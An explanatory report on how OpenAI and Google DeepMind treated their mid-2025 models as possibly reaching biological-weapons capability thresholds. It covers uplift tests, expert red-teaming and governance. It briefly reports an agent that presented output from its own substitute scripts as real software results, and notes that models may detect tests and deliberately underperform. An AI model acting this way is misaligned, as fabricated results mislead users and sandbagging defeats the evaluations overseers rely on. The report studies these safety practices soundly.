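# How OpenAI and Google DeepMind Acted on Possible Biological Weapons Capability in Their 2025 Models Before It Was Confirmed

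## Capability thresholds, tests and the rules in force in mid-2025

Since 2023 the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have been publishing policies that tie the release of a new model to tests for dangerous abilities. In these policies, a company describes the level at which an ability becomes dangerous, called a threshold, and commits to certain protections for any model that reaches it. Most of these policies cover biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, compares six companies' thresholds. The thresholds differ, but share the idea that a model becomes dangerous when it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help in obtaining, producing or using a biological weapon than the other resources open to them.

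In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each gave a model precautionary treatment, meaning that they applied the protections that belong to a capability threshold without having established that the model had reached it. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user. OpenAI put in place the safeguards it reserves for models able to help a novice make a biological weapon, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that this one could. Two weeks later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google DeepMind model that tries out several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached its threshold, and that it had added safeguards in the meantime. Both companies' decisions depended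 on what the tests could establish and on the wording of two policies that were then only a few months old.

### What uplift means

Language models learn from very large bodies of text, including scientific literature, so a model that helps a student plan an experiment may also help someone plan a harmful one. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists skills that include reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory work. The company warned that these could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled people make weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that such people still need laboratories and sensitive materials, but called those barriers "not absolute". It also told readers to expect its coming models to reach the level its policy labels High.

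Most of the concern is about beginners, because experts need a model less and are far outnumbered by people with a little training. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the need to measure how much models help low-skilled people, though several companies, including OpenAI, also have a threshold for help to experts.

A model matters here only for its uplift, the extra ability a person gains from it compared with a stated baseline, such as web search. Much of biology is already in textbooks and on the web, and a chatbot that repeats it changes little. If 2 in 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with web search alone, and 6 in 100 complete it with a model as well, the uplift is four percentage points, or a factor of three. The two figures give rather different impressions of the same result. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI encountered this problem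 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), their review of the biological tests of eight AI companies. They noted that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had set a danger threshold of five times a baseline score of 25 per cent. That would require a score of 125 per cent, which is possible only if the scale runs past 100, and Anthropic had not published the scale.

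Measured uplift also depends on the choice of baseline, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as an open question. A company that compares each new model with the tools available at the time may see small differences every year, even as the total help available keeps growing. A fixed baseline year prevents this but becomes less realistic over time. Uplift is also a poor measure of overall danger, because if nearly everyone in both groups succeeds, uplift is close to zero even though the danger is greater.

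### How companies test for it

Nobody can test the ability directly by having beginners try to make a weapon, so companies use proxies, which are tasks that stand in for that ability and that evaluators can set safely.

The cheapest proxy is a set of questions with fixed answers, which a computer can grade. By Ho and Berg's count, such sets made up about half of OpenAI's recent biological tests and about 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Three public ones recur. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers troubleshooting in virology lab work, and the answers to its questions are meant to be impossible to find online. (Google uses its earlier name, VMQA.) LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general skills of a biology research assistant, such as reading figures or spotting an error planted in a published protocol. The Weapons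 of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg thought the virology test was by far the most informative of the three because it draws on practical know-how that is rarely published, whereas many WMDP questions looked to them like a science quiz. The planted errors in LAB-Bench may not resemble the errors people make, and someone following a real protocol would have the correct version.

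Open-ended questions come closer to a real conversation. Google asked Deep Think such questions in biology, radiology and nuclear science, ranging from ones a non-expert might ask to ones only a specialist with a doctorate and years of experience could answer. Experts judged the replies for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness. Google left chemistry to outside testers. It also used expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model at length and try to get harmful help from it.

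The most direct proxy is an uplift study, in which some participants work with a model, others work without one, and researchers compare how the groups do. The task may be a written plan, as in a trial OpenAI ran with its older model GPT-4, or physical work with real biological materials in a "wet" laboratory. In SecureBio's post *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, wet-lab studies rank above question sets as evidence, but price is the obstacle, since a large enough wet-lab study costs millions of dollars, while a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop. Researchers might repeat such a study once a year, but companies release models far more often, so a result may describe a model that its maker has already replaced.

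Public models refuse many dangerous requests, so a low score with any of these methods might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. A determined user could perhaps still get past the refusals. Companies therefore test a helpful-only model, which is a version trained not to refuse, or at least switch off the outer layers of protection. Google tested Deep Think without the safeguards included in the released version.

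### Why a fail is more informative than a pass

If a beginner needs certain knowledge to make a weapon and has to get it from the model, a model that cannot answer questions about that knowledge cannot be the source of help. Even if the model can answer them, the beginner still has to carry out the work. Google states this assumption openly when it describes the information in its multiple-choice tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm.

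As models improve and more harmless ones pass a test, a pass becomes weaker evidence of dangerous capability, but a fail remains strong evidence against it. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 per cent belief that a model could give novices real help, and any model with that ability would pass a given test 99 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of harmless models also pass, a pass raises the belief to about 35 per cent and a fail cuts it to roughly 0.1 per cent. Once models have improved so much that 90 per cent of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the belief only to about 11 per cent, while a fail still cuts it to about 1 per cent.

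Ho and Berg judged that two of the three public question sets were largely saturated by mid-2025, meaning that leading models had little room left to improve. On the virology test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 per cent. Ho and Berg gave that result some weight because the test is hard and close to laboratory practice. They remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this form, calling good scores "highly ambiguous".

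Luca Righetti had described the problem a year earlier in the essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, where he wrote of a "weird one-directionality". Each time a model passes a test, critics can fairly object that the test was easier than the real task, and the company moves on to a harder one. Righetti feared that models would match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too thin to justify burdensome measures. He proposed starting with a trial hard enough that a positive result would convince most people. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet.

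The obstacles that knowledge tests don't measure are mostly physical. Laboratory work requires manual skill learned through practice, and equipment that is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg agreed that the companies' tests barely covered either obstacle, but doubted that the two were decisive, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum likewise cautioned that informational help alone may not be enough to produce a weapon, and advised companies to use their thresholds mainly to decide when to assess further or add safeguards. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) instead argued that, because the evidence was weak, policy effort should go first into specifying more precisely how a model would raise the risk of physical harm and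 into well-controlled, realistic tests. They warned against relying on assessments that lack rigour.

Failing a test rules out an ability only if the testers got the model's best performance, and SecureBio lists several reasons why they may not have. Search tools, extra training or better prompts can raise a score considerably, a motivated user may be more patient than a tester, and a model may detect the test and deliberately underperform. Scores are therefore usually lower bounds on a model's ability. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model could be catastrophic, whereas wrongly restricting a harmless one is mostly an inconvenience.

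Companies could release models that failed the tests and cite the failures as reassurance. Once models passed, companies lost that reassurance but still had no proof of danger, which is why some treated the models as a precaution as if they were dangerous. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, activating stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Ho and Berg considered the decision largely justified, although they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

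### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI adopted the policy that applied to ChatGPT agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), it was the first revision since December 2023, and it dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, leaving High and Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had since begun another rewrite, for reasons related to cyberattacks.

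Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three fields in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT and its competitors. This baseline fits another rule in the document, that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools. The document again gives 2021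 as an example for those tools.

A model reaches the Critical level, above High, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention. For a High model, OpenAI requires robust safeguards against misuse before external release and strong security controls to protect the model itself. For a Critical model, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The category also covers chemistry, but OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

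OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model its policy covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. Testers are supposed to approximate what a capable adversary could extract, so they use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses, and they treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. Slower investigations, called "deep dives", supply further evidence through methods such as expert red-teaming, consultation with specialists, or laboratory studies by outside organisations. However, Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a clear risk threshold for any of their individual biological tests.

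The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The SAG can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards, determine that it has not, or ask for deep-dive research if it needs more evidence. OpenAI describes the second option for cases in which the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds. No score decides the outcome by itself, because the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

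None of these options is a finding that a model possibly has High capability. On a literal reading, a group that could neither affirm nor exclude High capability would ask for more research. But a clause at the start of the framework's section on safeguards commits OpenAI to start work on the matching safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal determination. The clause does not mention releasing a model as High while its real capability is unresolved, but nothing in the text forbids it, and the standard of holistic judgment leaves the SAG plenty of room.

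Once safeguards exist, OpenAI describes them in a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The SAG then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. The SAG only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and may act without the group. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm this rigorously, say so publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

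### Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 2

Google organised its policy around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in the 4 February version that still applied when Deep Think came out, defines these as levels at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without protective measures. Google sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so. It describes the levels as conservative and acknowledges that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

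This version had a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, called CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if it can give a person or group with few resources significant help with dual-use scientific protocols, and that help makes them substantially more able to cause an event with mass casualties. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful applications. The baseline, given in a footnote, is a person who does not use generative AI systems. Google repeated the definition and baseline in the Deep Think model card on 1 August 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions of its levels with version 3 in September, and version 3.1 added a new kind of level in April 2026.

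Google runs early warning evaluations so that it can respond before a model reaches a CCL. These evaluations have an alert threshold, set short of the CCL as a safety margin, which indicates that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. When it introduced the scheme, Google DeepMind (2024) committed to testing often enough to have warning before a model reached a CCL. The first version of the framework aimed for a new round with every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Version 2 refers only to regular evaluation, which Ho and Berg pointed out is less precise.

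Google says that after an alert it assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan. The plan may pause release or further development if available protections are inadequate, or call for more testing if the model is still far from the CCL. A corporate body must approve the plan, and the framework names three that could do so: the Google DeepMind AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions for Deep Think.

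Once a model reaches a CCL, Google must develop safeguards and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. The safety case must cover how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and how well the safeguards withstand attack. A governance body must find it adequate before general release, and Google must update it afterwards as testers learn more. To protect a model at CBRN Uplift Level 1 from theft, Google recommends the second of the security levels developed by RAND, an American research institute. This level is fairly modest because Google reasons that poorly resourced actors are unlikely to be good at stealing models.

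Google has a good deal of discretion when a model has reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. It can write a safety case as part of its response plan, but the framework doesn't require one at that stage. OpenAI's framework has no comparable intermediate status. Its indicative thresholds resemble Google's alert thresholds, since both are scores that prompt a closer look, but OpenAI treats reaching one as a sign that the model may already have reached the relevant capability level, whereas Google's alert is meant to go off earlier. Google called its whole framework exploratory and said its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

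### The two thresholds side by side

| Element | OpenAI: High capability | Google: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "novice" actors, i.e. "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "a low-resourced actor" |
| How much help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "significantly assist" |
| Help with what | unspecified | "dual-use scientific protocols" |
| What must follow | it "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
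| Compared with what | "baseline of tools available in 2021" | "not using generative AI systems" |
| Weapons covered | biological and chemical | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |

Ho and Berg regarded the two levels as pretty similar, and for most purposes they are, but they differ in edge cases. OpenAI describes the person by training and Google by resources, so a wealthy beginner fits OpenAI's wording more easily and a trained biologist with no money fits Google's. OpenAI's test is whether the novice can create a known threat. Google's test covers the ability to cause mass casualties, including the steps after production, but it requires only a substantial increase in that ability, and a person could in principle gain one and still be unlikely to succeed. The baselines are nearly the same, except that OpenAI's is limited to the tools available in 2021, while Google's excludes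 only generative AI and includes later improvements in other tools.

Neither company put a number on "meaningful", "significantly" or "substantial", or stated how many novices a model must help, out of how many who try, with what probability of success, or in how much time. Google did not define a mass casualty event, and OpenAI mentioned thousands of victims in its general definition of severe harm but not in the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the High wording as unclear about what capability it meant. Righetti had asked a similar question about his own ideal trial, whether 5 per cent of participants succeeding would be enough to warrant drastic action or whether it would take 50 per cent.

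Anthropic's equivalent, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduced it, is more precise. It assumes an attacker with a basic scientific or technical background, funding and up to one year, and compares full use of the model with the online resources of 2023, but it does not put a figure on "significantly". The Forum concluded that developers must still judge how much uplift is acceptable, and that this subjectivity may make it hard to compare one company's verdict with another's.

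## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: the evidence and the decision to treat it as High

OpenAI had expected for months to reach the High threshold. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web over many steps and writes a report on what it finds. The tool ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April. In the accompanying safety report, the *Deep research system card*, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected models to cross that threshold soon and was preparing stronger safeguards and harder tests. It also encouraged others to prepare for a world where lack of information is a much smaller barrier to creating such threats, for example by tightening physical security around dangerous materials.

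The Safety Advisory Group still rated deep research medium, a level in the first version of the framework. In biology, medium meant a model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI also consulted experts who had seen the results and used the model a little. They thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by it. This is rather weak reassurance, since a person can get a lot of help without being fully enabled.

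In April OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" statement in its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, the first models it assessed under version 2 of the framework. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High in any category, so OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report. OpenAI thought o3 could help experts with planning, but that the risk was limited because they already know a great deal. It added that this ability might be an early sign of later developments.

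In its June post on biology, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before settling on safeguards. It acknowledged that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and cannot definitively predict misuse. It was investing in wet-laboratory studies of how novices manage harmless proxy tasks, but was putting protections in place without waiting for the results. OpenAI was already running early versions of these protections on o3, which it still placed below High, and had used them to improve its detection systems and "work out the kinks" in human review. For a High model, it was prepared to delay the release, limit who could use the model, or switch off features.

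Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was more specific about timing in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High but giving no date. The worry was that novices would replicate threats that experts already know well, and Heidecke did not think models were yet creating entirely new ones. Heidecke thought safeguards that worked 99 per cent of the time would not be enough because the company needed "near perfection".

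### Scores on the question sets

ChatGPT agent combined deep research's searching with the abilities of Operator, an earlier OpenAI tool that controls a web browser. It also had a terminal for running code and could connect to a user's own files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), released with the product on 17 July, described it as a model in the same family as o3. OpenAI tested the agent on four sets of biology questions that it had already used on deep research and o3.

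The long-form questions ask for sensitive information across five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience working with dangerous agents in national security. Another OpenAI model graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and a biosecurity expert checked that its grading was sound.

SecureBio's virology set has 350 unpublished questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and some of the questions depend on images. People averaged 40 per cent on it.

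ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, consists of questions about published procedures with errors planted in them. Each question gives the result of following the faulty procedure and asks for the fix. OpenAI used 108 of these questions without the multiple-choice options, which makes them harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. Their median score was 42 per cent and their consensus score was 54 per cent.

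The last set, also by Gryphon Scientific, covers tacit knowledge, which people in a field have but rarely write down. Anyone answering would have to track down a paper's authors or have tried the procedure to be sure of being right. An expert at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates scored 63 per cent, and the expert consensus scored 80 per cent. Nobody has published the questions, so a model cannot look up the answers.

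OpenAI's figures for the three products were as follows.

| Question set | Human baseline | Deep research (February) | o3 (April) | ChatGPT agent (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk | none given | above 20% at every stage | above 20% at every stage | above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | average 40% | 62% | above 40% | above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | median 42%, consensus 54% | 28% | 43%, later revised to below 42% | highest of the models, but below 42% |
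| Tacit knowledge | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | 68% to 72% | between 63% and 80% | between 63% and 80% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because OpenAI tested versions with different training and settings. For example, deep research's 62 per cent came from a version without safety training, and its 28 per cent came from the released version.

Even so, the July results show no clear jump in capability. The agent did no better than its predecessors in virology, and on tacit knowledge it stayed in the range that deep research had reached in February. It scored highest only on ProtocolQA, where it was still below the median scientist. The most worrying score in the April system card was o3's on the same test, which beat that median by one percentage point, or about one of 108 questions. Before deciding to treat the agent as High, OpenAI did more to remove contamination, which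 inflates scores when a model with web access can find a test's answers online, and o3's score fell below the median.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, also beat the human average in virology, so that baseline no longer separated one model from another. On tacit knowledge, models had long beaten most individual experts but never the experts' consensus, which could count as a pass or a fail. OpenAI's framework requires an indicative threshold for each automated test, which would settle the matter, but OpenAI gave none for the four sets in the card. It also did not explain why a score of 20 per cent on the long-form questions was worth noting.

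There may be a simpler reason why the scores barely moved. OpenAI wrote that many of its tests aim to measure whether a model can reason or solve problems, and that a model can score well without doing either if it finds the answer online. But ChatGPT agent's main advance was in finding information, combining it and acting on it, which tests of what a model can work out for itself could easily miss.

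### What the outside experts found

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tried a helpful-only version of the agent through the ordinary ChatGPT platform. They concluded that it performed better than o3 on tasks that benefit from retrieving and analysing several sources, and at roughly o3's level on other tasks. They thought the improvement gave the agent some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

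Part of the testers' evidence came from small, hand-picked sets of questions. They chose hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in no more than 3 of 10 attempts, and control questions, which o3 always got right. At least one human expert had answered every question correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they used 15 hard questions and 10 controls. The agent got the controls right and failed the hard questions, just as o3 had.

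SecureBio also used 10 questions from each of two unpublished tests, one on practical work with dangerous human pathogens and one on general molecular biology. The product seemed to change during this testing. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. These results are weak evidence of what the agent could do when it worked properly.

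The agent's most notable result was on World-Class Biology, which SecureBio built from scenarios contributed by very experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

OpenAI reported that the agent had "significantly outperformed" o3 on this subset, but ten questions are weak evidence. If the agent had been only as good as o3, with a 15 per cent chance of getting each question right, it would still have scored four or more about one time in twenty. The comparison also favours the agent, because when testers choose questions that one model failed, some of those failures will be bad luck, and that model's score will understate its ability. If o3's true rate was 20 per cent, chance alone would give four or more correct answers about one time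 in eight. However, SecureBio selected the hard virology questions in much the same way, and the agent showed no improvement on those. The contrast fits SecureBio's account that the agent had improved at searching the literature, although SecureBio had picked the ten questions with that ability in mind.

The agent's results were mixed on tasks that required it to use tools. It got a perfect score in nearly every run of Fragment Design, a task in which it writes code to design pieces of DNA for a common assembly technique. It partly succeeded at Pathogen Acquisition, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. In a third task, it failed to install or run a piece of biological design software, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as if it came from the software. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same thing.

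Two of the group's virologists, with six and ten years of hands-on experience with highly dangerous human viruses, also spent about ten hours probing the model. They found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. They could also get usable answers to several related requests in one conversation, which they saw as a clearer route to potential harm.

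OpenAI then ran its own sessions with seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the agent and filled in a survey. They rated their success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. On requests for knowledge, such as retrieving or troubleshooting a protocol, the agent performed on average like a subject-matter expert. It did worse on tasks that required it to take actions, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches.

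The surveyed experts also saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgement. The agent could perhaps reduce days of research to minutes. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate who knows some biology, would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The agent also made mistakes in details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

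These findings don't fully match the High threshold, which concerns novices, defined by OpenAI as people with a basic relevant technical background. The undergraduate fits that definition well and the experienced graduate student less well, so the experts saw the clearest benefit for people at or beyond the edge of the group. Their remark about the persistent novice does concern the group, but it is a judgement about what might happen. The exercise also had no comparison group. Seven people compared the agent with models and resources they already knew, and it is unclear how well their impressions predict what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

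Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the model, without its safeguards, could pose a more severe danger by helping someone design a new biological threat. Its experts wrote scenarios for the test and rated none of the conversations as Critical. The model summarised the published literature effectively, but they found no significant uplift beyond existing resources in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous. This is evidence against the Critical level, but it doesn't settle whether the model reached High, which concerns known threats. Signature Science had run a similar exercise on deep research in February, with 31 scenarios, and found none that reached "high" or "critical". For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported only that no conversations were rated Critical.

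OpenAI treated all its results as lower bounds on the agent's ability, and SecureBio's trouble with the 15-second answers is an example of a test that understated it. OpenAI also said that its confidence intervals may be too narrow for small question sets, because they capture how much results vary when the same questions are repeated but not the full variation in difficulty between questions.

### The argument from small steps

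OpenAI treated the release as High on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. It cited "an incremental improvement" over earlier models that were already close to the High threshold, without tying the decision to a particular test. It also wrote that each recent gain "may appear minor" in isolation, but that it believed such steps together can move a model across the threshold.

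This argument helps avoid a real mistake. A company that compares each model only with the last one can pass the threshold without any single release appearing to cross it. In principle, OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents this, but none of the capability tests in the card compared the agent with the tools of 2021. The question sets compared it with earlier models and with scientists, and the expert sessions collected opinions. OpenAI ran its one study with people from outside biology through the product's ordinary interface, to test the safeguards. Without a direct measurement of uplift over 2021, reasoning from the trend was probably the best substitute available.

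It is a weak substitute, though, because a trend doesn't show where the threshold is. If models keep improving in small steps, one will eventually cross it, but that could have been o3, ChatGPT agent or a model released a year later. A company therefore has good reason to assume that its latest model is close to the threshold, but can't tell from the trend whether the model has crossed it.

OpenAI was right about the trend. SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard with more than three years of results from nine companies' models, and reports that frontier models have surpassed human-expert baselines and continue to improve. These results strengthen the case for having prepared early, but they do not settle how much ChatGPT agent could help a novice in July 2025, because they come from the same sort of tests.

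### Why ChatGPT agent and not o3

The argument from small steps applied to o3 almost as well. In both February and April, OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of High and that it expected rapid progress. o3's ProtocolQA result in April also looked, at the time, better than the one the agent would get in July. Yet the Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 was below High, and OpenAI never published an explanation of what separated o3 from the agent.

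The two decisions could still be consistent. Suppose a company applies its safeguards once it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If it puts o3 at 20 per cent and the agent at 30 per cent, it should treat only the agent as High, even though the two models are close. But OpenAI did not publish a cut-off or an estimate for either model, so outsiders cannot check whether the agent's gain was large enough to justify a different decision.

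The most likely change was in the agent's ability to gather and combine information, which both SecureBio and OpenAI's seven experts singled out. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, from Transformer's weekly AI newsletter, pointed to the same evidence, saying that the agent seemed riskier than earlier models on World-Class Biology, on the pathogen acquisition task and in the expert sessions, but performed much like o3 on other tests. If that reading is right, OpenAI gave more weight to a handful of experts and ten questions than to several hundred questions that showed almost no change.

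That would be defensible. OpenAI's framework allows holistic judgement, and a specialist who watches a model work through a long request may notice things that a fixed question misses. But it makes the decision hard to reproduce, because seven other experts might have reached a different conclusion. Deep research could also search the web, and OpenAI had rated it Medium, so ChatGPT agent's improvement must have been one of degree.

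Another possible reason OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, but not o3, is that the safeguards were ready by July. In April OpenAI was still "intensifying" its investment in them, in June it was trying out early versions on o3, and in July it had a full set. A High classification in April would have obliged OpenAI to finish that work before releasing o3. Under the framework, readiness should play no part, since a model's capability determines which safeguards it needs. OpenAI has not suggested that readiness influenced the classification, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it did. Still, a precaution is much easier to apply once it exists, so the same small doubt could have led to different decisions in April and July.

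OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High, but not o3, also mattered in August, when it was preparing to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models so that anyone could run and modify them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and found that it did worse than o3 on most tests. This result counted in favour of release because OpenAI had determined that o3 was below High. The paper described ChatGPT agent, by contrast, as a model that OpenAI had "treated as" High. If OpenAI had extended the same precaution to o3, the comparison would have been much less reassuring.

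### What OpenAI's staff added

Two OpenAI employees publicly defended the decision in more confident language than the system card's. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, rejected the idea that models only repeat what a search engine would find, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*. Barak wrote that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today", and that, based on OpenAI's tests and experts, "the risk is very real". Barak could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections.

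Barak also gave a reason for concentrating on biology. Materials for nuclear and radiological weapons are harder to obtain than materials for biological ones, so protection against biological weapons depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He said that without its safeguards, ChatGPT agent could narrow the knowledge gap and give advice "closer to a subject matter expert". The seven experts had reported something very similar about the agent's answers, and Barak's statement is the best public indication that their sessions weighed heavily in the decision. But his statement concerns knowledge, and the same experts had said that inexperienced users would still lack the practical skills.

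In a thread about the launch, Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described a lower threshold for High than the one in OpenAI's framework. Gu wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if, without safety controls, it "could significantly lower barriers to bio misuse—even if risk isn't certain". The framework defines High by what a model enables novices to do, and the definition does not mention uncertainty. On Gu's version, ChatGPT agent would have met the threshold outright, and OpenAI would not have needed to classify it as High as a precaution. Gu's version would also make it hard to explain why o3 did not meet the threshold, since OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp when it released o3.

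Some accounts of the launch made OpenAI's precautionary decision sound like a finding. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as" High, but Barak and Gu both called it the first model that OpenAI had classified as High. Nolan told Fortune's readers that the classification meant the model can give novices meaningful help, which OpenAI had said it could not establish.

### Reactions

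Nikki Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), welcomed the decision. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* lists applying the High label "even without definitive evidence of risk" among the practices that other developers should copy, along with the detail of the system card and the use of outside testers. Teran asked whether the protections would work, including how well they would resist attempts to get around them and how quickly OpenAI would detect a malicious user. Teran did not ask whether the evidence justified the label, which makes sense for someone who supports precaution even when the evidence is not definitive.

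Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, had raised that issue in June, before the agent existed. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that the results in the o3 card seemed to suggest dangerous capability and certainly did not rule it out, since the model did well on the long-form questions and matched or beat human experts on the other sets. His main complaint was that OpenAI did not explain how it got from these scores to its "on the cusp" judgment, or what result would change that judgment.

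"Matched or beat" slightly overstates o3's results, since it scored well below the experts' consensus on ProtocolQA and below it on tacit knowledge, but the complaint about reasoning still holds. OpenAI partly addressed that complaint in July. It gave a reason for the classification, the argument from small steps, and published details of the outside assessments, including the agent's failures. But it still did not state what score would have led it to keep the agent below High, and it did not revisit o3.

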